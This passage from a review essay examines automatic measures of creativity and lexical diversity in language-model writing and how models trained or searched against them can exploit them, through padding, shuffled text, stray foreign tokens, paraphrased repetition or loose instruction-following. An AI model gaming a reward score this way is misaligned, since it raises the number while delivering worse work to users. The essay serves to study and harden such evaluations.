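| 1 | 3.81 | 1.53 | 1.69 |

With no penalty, the optimiser found prompts that produced extremely varied answers, but their average quality was below 3, the score for a competent answer that does what the user asked. Even the smallest penalty restored quality and removed nearly half of the diversity, so much of the original variety must have come from bad answers. SEPO did better at similar quality, scoring 3.62 for quality, 3.54 for diversity and 3.52 for novelty, so a well-designed search can gain some variety with a modest loss of quality.

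The quality figures in that comparison come from gpt-oss-20b, the same model that checked quality during SEPO's search. It rated SEPO's answers about a quarter of a point higher than Gemini did. It may give higher ratings in general, or the search may have found prompts that produce answers it rates especially highly. No person rated any of the answers. Chen and colleagues write that "behavioral separation does not establish response quality", and they call for studies with human readers.

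Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, searched instead for personas, short descriptions of a person whose point of view the model should take. They chose personas that were far apart in meaning and then asked for unusual uses of everyday objects. Compared with using no persona, their evolutionary search increased the spread of the answers by 78.8%, originality ratings by 26.1% and overall creativity ratings by 13.9%. A language model supplied the ratings. The percentages come from different scales, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the spread, which is closest to what the search maximised, rose by far the most. Moon and colleagues also used the DAT as one of three benchmarks, months after Nakajima and colleagues had shown that random nouns beat leading models on it.

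### Training for variety

Training can raise a score much more than any search over prompts can. But none of these researchers trained a model with lexical richness as its only reward and then asked readers about its writing. The prediction that such training would harm creativity is an inference from what the formulas leave out and from what happened when developers trained models on other targets.

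The closest thing to a direct test involves creative preference optimisation, a 2025 method that trains a model on a weighted mixture of creativity signals, including perplexity as a measure of surprise. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, compared a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way with the standard version. The trained version's stories were more varied in meaning and plot, but an LLM judge rated them lower for relevance to the prompt (3.09 out of 5, down from 3.99) and coherence (3.45, down from 3.69). One would expect this result from rewarding surprise too heavily, but the comparison covers only one model, and perplexity's contribution can't be separated from that of the other signals.

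Sahu and colleagues took a different route with their own method, CreativeInstruct, which used no word score in training. It builds on the observation that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, writes more varied prose than the same model after it has learned to follow instructions. The researchers had the two versions write answers together. The base model supplied most of the words where many continuations were plausible, and the instructed model supplied the punctuation and the predictable words. The researchers then marked the base model's passages with special tags and trained the instructed model on 12,000 of these answers to teach it when to write more freely.

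Word scores mostly rose anyway. The table compares each instructed model before and after the training. GPT-5 mini rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The last column gives a rating from 1 to 10 by a model trained to predict people's preferences about writing.

| Model | Distinct-1 | Coherence | Relevance | Predicted writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.261 → 0.366 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
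| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.252 → 0.305 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.247 → 0.288 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.207 → 0.304 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.220 → 0.202 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

In the article's results, relevance and coherence fell for all five models, with relevance down half a point on average. According to its summary, however, the method improves diversity "without sacrificing quality". Predicted writing quality rose for four of the models, so the stories may have been better written but less faithful to the prompt. Greater lexical diversity can't fully explain the drop in relevance, because relevance fell most for Qwen3 32B, the only model whose lexical diversity also fell.

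Human readers compared stories from the standard and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody tested whether richer wording explained their preferences. Three annotators divided up 50 prompts, 14 of which all three judged. For each prompt, they saw five short stories from each version side by side. They preferred the trained version for creativity 70.3% of the time and for diversity 57.4% of the time, but only the creativity result was statistically significant. If varied wording had driven the preference, the advantage in diversity should have been clearer. More varied names may have mattered more. Language models often reuse names and settings, such as Elias and the lighthouse, so it was a real improvement that the share of names unique among stories for the same prompt rose from 18% to 37%.

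The annotators' judgements of quality agreed less often than chance would predict, so the researchers left them out. The human test therefore can't confirm or contradict the fall in the automatic quality ratings. The sample was also small, and the annotators were students with technical backgrounds. Still, the experiment suggests that lexical diversity can rise as a by-product of a change that readers welcome, which is different from training on lexical diversity itself.

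### A word count with a safeguard

Some designers of word measures expect developers to train models on these measures. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, proposed three automatic scores for very short Persian literary texts, often a single sentence. They scored elaboration, or richness of detail, by counting the different content words in a text. Across 200 texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5, this count had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of elaboration.

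That is a strong result for such a simple count, and better than the best LLM judge's result on the human texts. But the same annotators' ratings of elaboration had a correlation of only 0.25 with their ratings of overall creativity. If the word count is related to creativity only through elaboration, with which its correlation is 0.67, its correlation with creativity would be about 0.67 × 0.25, or 0.17. The count also isn't adjusted for length, so a model rewarded for a high count could raise its score by writing more, or by listing as many nouns as it can.

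Modarres and colleagues added a separate quality score to prevent this kind of reward hacking. A program damages a text by deleting some words and shuffling others, and a language model calculates the perplexity of the damaged copies and of the original:

r = average perplexity of the damaged copies / perplexity of the text

quality = r / (1 + r)

Damaging a sensible sentence makes it much harder to predict, so r is high, but damaging a jumble makes little difference because it is already hard to predict. The original texts had an average quality of 0.848, which corresponds to damaged copies about 5.6 times as perplexing as the originals. After the researchers shuffled half the words in each text, quality fell to 0.614, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6.

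The safeguard detects shuffled text, but how well it would work in training depends on how a developer uses it. Suppose the developer multiplies its quality score by CLIN's originality score, which rises with perplexity. Shuffling half of the words would cut the quality score by 28%, but if it also doubled the text's perplexity, the product would still rise by about 45%, and the model would learn to shuffle. It would be safer to give a score of zero to any text below a minimum quality. Neither method would stop fluent padding, because a well-formed but pointless sentence also gets harder to predict when a program damages it. Modarres and colleagues tested the safeguard only on shuffled text, left it out of their main analyses, and didn't train a model on any of these scores.

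### Word measures as alarms

Word measures can be more useful when nobody is trying to raise them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. In the standard method, used as a baseline, an LLM judge scores each story against a fixed list of criteria, and training reinforces high-scoring stories. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version, according to a separate judge, fluctuated and stopped improving within a few hundred steps.

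The model had also become less varied. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell to 73% of its starting value. The stories repeated more n-grams, and some contained stray non-English tokens. Repetition is easy to compute during training, and here its rise accompanied a failure that the reward didn't show.

The model still beat its untrained self in 57.5% of comparisons on one benchmark, so it had learned something from the fixed criteria before the gains ran out. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes different symptoms, including over-explanation and a bias towards length, when models exploit learned reward models for writing.

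In a further experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained models for 200 steps on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion rose steadily throughout, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The criterion was therefore a good guide to quality for only about the first half of training, and anyone monitoring its score alone would have missed the later decline.

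To fix this, they added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half of the total weight. They also had the judge compare stories in pairs instead of scoring each one alone. Entropy then stayed at 93% of its starting value, and improvement continued past 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to those from the untrained model 70.5% of the time. The annotators didn't read stories from the fixed-criteria model, so the evidence that it had stopped improving comes from LLM judges.

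Repetition is a useful warning sign partly because the judge's score didn't include it. A model that repeats itself far more than it used to is probably writing worse, even though a writer like Beckett can repeat himself on purpose. High diversity is much weaker evidence that the writing is good.

The stray foreign tokens show why an alarm for low diversity isn't enough. Suppose a 1,000-word story contains 450 different words, for a type–token ratio of 0.450. Adding 20 different foreign words would raise the ratio to 0.461. It would also raise the story's lexical rarity and n-gram novelty, so all three measures would improve. A developer should therefore look into any sudden change in these measures from the model's earlier output, including a rise.

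A metric used as a warning sign also stops being an independent check if developers add it to the reward. If they penalize repeated n-grams, for example, the model can avoid the penalty by repeating the same idea in different words. GPT-4's endings for Kafka's story repeated ideas in this way.

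## Measures that combine novelty with appropriateness

Creativity requires appropriateness as well as novelty, so several research groups have built scores that include both. Others have replaced word counts with measures of meaning, or pooled many tests into one benchmark. All these scores are proxies, so developers can exploit them too.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine n-gram novelty with quality. N is the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the model's training data. Q is GPT-4o's rating of the text's quality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

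score = 2NQ / (N + Q)

The score is close to zero if either N or Q is. Multiplying N by Q has the same effect, but a plain average doesn't, as three imaginary texts show.

| Text | N | Q | Plain average | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumbled words | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Page copied from a classic | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Competent, fairly original story | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

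The plain average ranks the jumble first and can't distinguish the copied page from the story. The other two methods rank the story first, but they work only if the evaluator combines N and Q for each text before averaging over texts. A model that wrote half jumbles and half copied pages would average 0.50 for N and 0.55 for Q. The harmonic mean of those averages is 0.52, which is higher than the competent story's score.

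Padmakumar and colleagues combine novelty and appropriateness into one score for each text. As they raised the temperature of OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2.0, n-gram novelty kept rising, but the combined score rose at first and then fell as quality collapsed.

The harmonic mean can still go up when a text gets worse. It is most sensitive to the lower component, which for short sequences is usually n-gram novelty. When the researchers asked OLMo-7B-Instruct for more novel children's stories, 4-gram novelty rose from 0.171 to 0.190 and quality fell from 0.852 to 0.780. The combined score rose by 0.019, although quality fell almost four times as much as novelty rose. The plain average would have fallen. A developer who optimises the harmonic mean might therefore get steadily weaker stories, though not pure nonsense.

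GPT-4o's quality ratings correlated with people's at 0.53 to 0.62. This supports only the quality half of the score, because nobody compared the combined score with readers' ratings of creativity. The quality rating also measures compliance more than merit. A line of poetry earned its five points mostly by following the instruction, making sense and being grammatical, so a dull line could get full marks. A close paraphrase of a famous passage could score well on both novelty and quality, and the researchers acknowledge that n-gram novelty misses such copying.

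The article concludes that language models' writing is less novel than people's, but its results are more mixed. OLMo-7B-Instruct's lines of poetry scored significantly higher than human lines at all three n-gram lengths tested. In the story task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the comparison texts.

### Setting a minimum standard

Quality is easier to check in code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a program's quality by its novelty, so a program that fails its tests scores zero however unusual it is. On a sample of programs, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.78 with experts' rankings. That is much higher than any word measure has achieved with whole stories, but fiction has no equivalent of a software test.

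The novelty half of this score is easier to exploit. It adds the distance between two programs' embeddings to the share of four-character sequences that they don't have in common. Renaming every variable would change many of those sequences without changing the method. A needlessly roundabout program might also pass every test and count as creative. Wang and colleagues report checks for superficial edits and length, but a program written to exploit the formula would be a harder test of the score.

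*CreativeGame* (2026) describes a reward for generating video games, designed partly because optimising an LLM judge's score could produce games that only "sound creative". The reward adds points for features such as new game mechanics, subtracts points for purely cosmetic changes, and then halves the total if the game fails when run. Halving may be too lenient, because if each feature is scored from 0 to 1, a broken game with full marks for invention would get 0.40, while a working game with 30% of those marks would get 0.34. Giving broken games a reward of zero would prevent this.

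Nakajima and colleagues added a minimum standard to the Divergent Association Task (DAT) after random nouns had beaten every model on the original. In their Conditional DAT, a model gets a cue word and must name ten nouns that are as different as possible from each other but still related to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. The program scores novelty as in the DAT, and appropriateness by how close the nouns are to the cue:

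appropriateness = 100 × (1 + cosine similarity)

A model passes if its average appropriateness over 539 cues is significantly higher than that of random nouns. The program then ranks passing models by novelty alone. All 15 models passed at every temperature tested, and the smaller, faster ones generally ranked highest. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that larger models' training makes their answers more appropriate but less novel, and stress that this is a hypothesis.

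The ranking may instead favour models that follow the instruction loosely. Nouns closely related to the same cue tend to be related to each other, so drifting away from the cue raises novelty. The standard does little to prevent this, because with so many cues a model can pass by scoring only about 0.2 standard deviations above the random nouns in appropriateness. At the usual temperature, even the weakest model scored about 2.5 above. A model that answered one cue in six properly and gave random nouns for the rest would almost certainly pass, and would probably come first. Applying the standard to each list of nouns, instead of to the model's average, would close this loophole.

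The Conditional DAT is an improvement because a purely random list no longer gets the highest score. But there is no evidence yet that its rankings match people's judgements of creativity. The researchers collected only 99 lists from 11 people, to compare with the models' lists. The rankings also depend on the choice of embeddings. Three kinds produced similar rankings of the models, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, but the rankings from a fourth, BERT, did not correlate significantly with the others.

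A minimum standard can also be too strict. Li-Chun Lu and colleagues had an LLM judge rate 300 film plots and counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all written by people. There were therefore no false positives, but the other 147 human plots failed. The judge's accuracy was 51%, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. A lower threshold might have worked better.

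### Measures of meaning

Semantic entropy measures how many different ideas a model considers, however it words them. Researchers first used it to detect false answers to factual questions, where a wide spread of meanings suggests that the model is unsure. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, apply it to tasks with many good answers, such as solving a practical problem with everyday objects:

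1. The model writes ten alternatives for the next step of its solution.
2. A second language model puts two alternatives in the same group if each implies the other.
3. A program adds up the probabilities of the alternatives in each group, after adjusting for length, and rescales the totals to add up to 1.
4. The program calculates the entropy of the groups.
5. The most likely alternative becomes part of the solution, and the process repeats until the solution is complete. The final score is the average entropy over all the steps.

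If the k groups have probabilities p₁ to p_k, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k)

Suppose the ten alternatives are equally likely. If they are ten wordings of one idea, they form one group and H is 0. Five ideas with two wordings each give 1.61, and ten different ideas give 2.30, the maximum. Distinct-n could be high in all three cases.

To validate semantic entropy, three annotators compared three models' solutions to 50 practical problems and chose which model had the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy's agreement with their choices was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for a simple embedding distance, 0.37 for distinct-1 and 0.34 for distinct-2.

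This is good evidence that measures of meaning track the range of a model's ideas better than word counts do, but weak evidence that semantic entropy is the best of them. The annotators read five solutions per model, whereas the agreement of 0.56 comes from entropy measured along a single solution. When Tan and colleagues used five, agreement fell to 0.48, about the same as for embedding distance. With only 150 comparisons, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

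Semantic entropy's correlation with word measures also varies widely. With distinct-1, it ranged from −0.24 to 0.38 across four models on practical problems, from 0.18 to 0.57 on research ideas, and from −0.01 to 0.39 on stories. Tan and colleagues argue that this is expected because semantic entropy measures ideas instead of wording. That may be right, but in their conclusion they also count agreement with surface measures as support for semantic entropy. If both high and low correlations count in its favour, these figures can't test it.

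On practical problems, the 14 models all scored close to the measure's maximum. Their scores ranged from 1.96 to 2.19, equivalent to seven to nine equally likely ideas out of a possible ten. The grouping model agreed with people on only 78% of 55 test pairs, and whenever it fails to recognise a paraphrase, it counts one idea as two. Because the scores are so close, such errors could easily change the models' ranking.

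Semantic entropy also ignores appropriateness. Ten unrelated jumbles of words should form ten groups and get the maximum score. Vicuna 7B, an old and weak model, tied for the highest entropy on practical problems but had the lowest overall score for feasibility, safety and effectiveness (0.22, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o). Tan and colleagues therefore report a separate score for how well a model fulfils the task. Even with this score, semantic entropy describes the alternatives a model produces, so it can't show whether one finished story is more original than another.

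The Semantic Novelty Score applies to finished texts. Li-Chun Lu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the five most distinct concepts from each text, then averaged the distances between the concepts' embeddings. They tried it on 30 supposedly creative and 30 supposedly uncreative texts of each kind.

| Texts | Creative | Uncreative |
|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 0.447 | 0.421 |
| Practical solutions | 0.402 | 0.402 |
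| Research papers | 0.420 | 0.435 |

The score was slightly higher for human film plots than for models' plots, identical for unconventional and conventional solutions, and slightly lower for accepted papers than for rejected ones. None of the differences is statistically significant. A modest difference could go undetected in samples of 30, and some of the labels are doubtful, but the score clearly doesn't separate the groups well.

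One likely reason is that a story can combine distant concepts without being original. A farm boy, a sword, a dragon, a prophecy and a tavern have little in common as concepts, but a story that contains all five is familiar. Wide-ranging stories may even be less satisfying. Among the 200 stories that Tutone and colleagues asked people to rate, those whose sentences were further apart in meaning tended to get slightly lower ratings. The researchers suggest that good stories balance variety with a coherent theme.

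### Batteries of tests

A benchmark with many tests should be harder to exploit than a single score. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tasks in creative writing, divergent thinking (thinking of many different answers) and logical reasoning. It groups 17 measures into quality, novelty and diversity. It tested 17 models, and newer ones have since overtaken them all. The tasks include the DAT and the Creativity Index, so the benchmark shares some of their faults.

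Before using an LLM judge for a subjective measure, the researchers checked whether it could replace a human annotator. They left out one annotator at a time and compared how well that annotator and the judge each agreed with the rest. With a small margin in its favor, the judge had to win more than half of these comparisons. This check is stricter than those most benchmarks use, but it shows only that the judge is about as good as one person on the texts tested.

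The article reports that success in one domain rarely carries over to another. The published averages for the three domains do correlate at 0.62 to 0.68 across all 17 models, but most of that correlation comes from the gap between seven stronger models and ten weaker ones. Among the ten weaker models, creative writing and logical reasoning correlate at −0.43, and the other two correlations are below 0.15. The benchmark can therefore tell a strong model from a weak one, but which of the weaker models ranks as more creative depends on the domain. The three correlations among the weaker models are imprecise because they are based on only ten models.

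The novelty measures are also inconsistent with each other. Across 17 models, surprise in short stories had a correlation of −0.25 with unusual solutions to coding problems. With so few models, this could be due to chance, but it doesn't support treating the two as measures of one ability.

Because the overall score is a plain average, a system with no quality but perfect novelty and diversity would score 0.67 and rank second out of 18, behind only DeepSeek-V3. Hou and colleagues give the danger of random words as a reason for measuring quality, and they recommend choosing among the three separate scores according to the application. They also suggest making models more creative by training them on the benchmark's tasks. This might help, but the benchmark would then no longer be an independent test of whether the training had worked.

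### Tests that reward variety

In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern objects to "simple scalars which can be computed on a single sample and get Goodharted". Gwern proposes comparing many of a model's outputs instead, which would expose a model that keeps telling the same story. The essay describes more than 20 possible tests but reports no results for them.

In the Telephone Game, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before two successive stories are the same. A model that reuses a few plots should soon produce the same story twice in a row. But a model that summarises badly might never do so, and it would then get the highest score.

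In another test, a model free-associates and the evaluator counts the different words it produces. This measures lexical diversity again, so a model could score well by reciting a dictionary. Gwern's test with Fermi problems is harder to game. It uses questions such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago, which people can estimate in several ways. The evaluator discards any answer that is wrong by a factor of more than 100 and measures the variety of the rest. This would exclude most random numbers, though a model could still reach a reasonable number by nonsensical reasoning.

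### A procedure for checking a creativity score

The following procedure draws on methods and failures from the studies in this and earlier sections. No study has proposed or tested it as a whole.

| Check | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a story with a padded version of it | The score doesn't rise | The score depends on length |
| Score shuffled text, random word lists and good stories written for the wrong prompt | All score well below suitable stories | The score ignores sense or context |
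| Rewrite the same idea in plainer words | A score for ideas hardly changes | The score depends on vocabulary |
| Compare scores with blind expert ratings | Higher-scoring texts get higher ratings | The score is a poor proxy from the start |
| Optimise for the score, then collect new blind ratings | Ratings rise about as much as predicted | The score fails under optimisation pressure |

The first three checks can rule out a bad score before anyone pays for ratings. A score based on topic might accept a shuffled story about a shipwreck, because it still contains words about ships, whereas a random list of words has no topic. A fluent story written for the wrong prompt reveals whether a score measures only fluency, because the story makes sense but doesn't fit the prompt.

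A human editor should write the plainer versions, as in the vocabulary experiment suggested earlier. The evaluator should also test the reverse by putting a stock idea into elaborate language. It is reasonable for a measure of style to change in both tests, but a measure of ideas shouldn't give the stock idea a higher score for its elaborate wording. Padmakumar and colleagues' score would probably change in the first test, since plainer wording is more likely to contain common n-grams.

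For the fourth check, experts should read the texts in their original language without knowing who wrote them or how they scored. The texts should be the kind the evaluator wants to judge, with several answers to each prompt, because a score that distinguishes between prompts may not distinguish between answers to the same prompt. About 85 texts would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Gwern considers human raters too slow and expensive, and warns that many now cheat by using AI. These are good reasons to supervise the experts and keep the sample small, but without human ratings, the evaluator would only learn whether one automatic score agrees with another.

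The last check should compare average ratings, because selection weakens the correlation even when the score still works. If the correlation is 0.3 among ordinary drafts for the same prompts, experts' ratings of the top scorer out of 100 should be about 0.75 standard deviations above average, as calculated earlier. Comparing 30 of these top scorers with 30 randomly chosen drafts would usually detect a gain of that size. If the top scorers are rated no better than the random drafts, the score has probably stopped working at that level of selection. If they are rated worse, optimising for the score is making the drafts worse.

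The evaluator should repeat the last check under as much optimization pressure as the developer plans to apply, such as training or a search over prompts, and again whenever that pressure increases.
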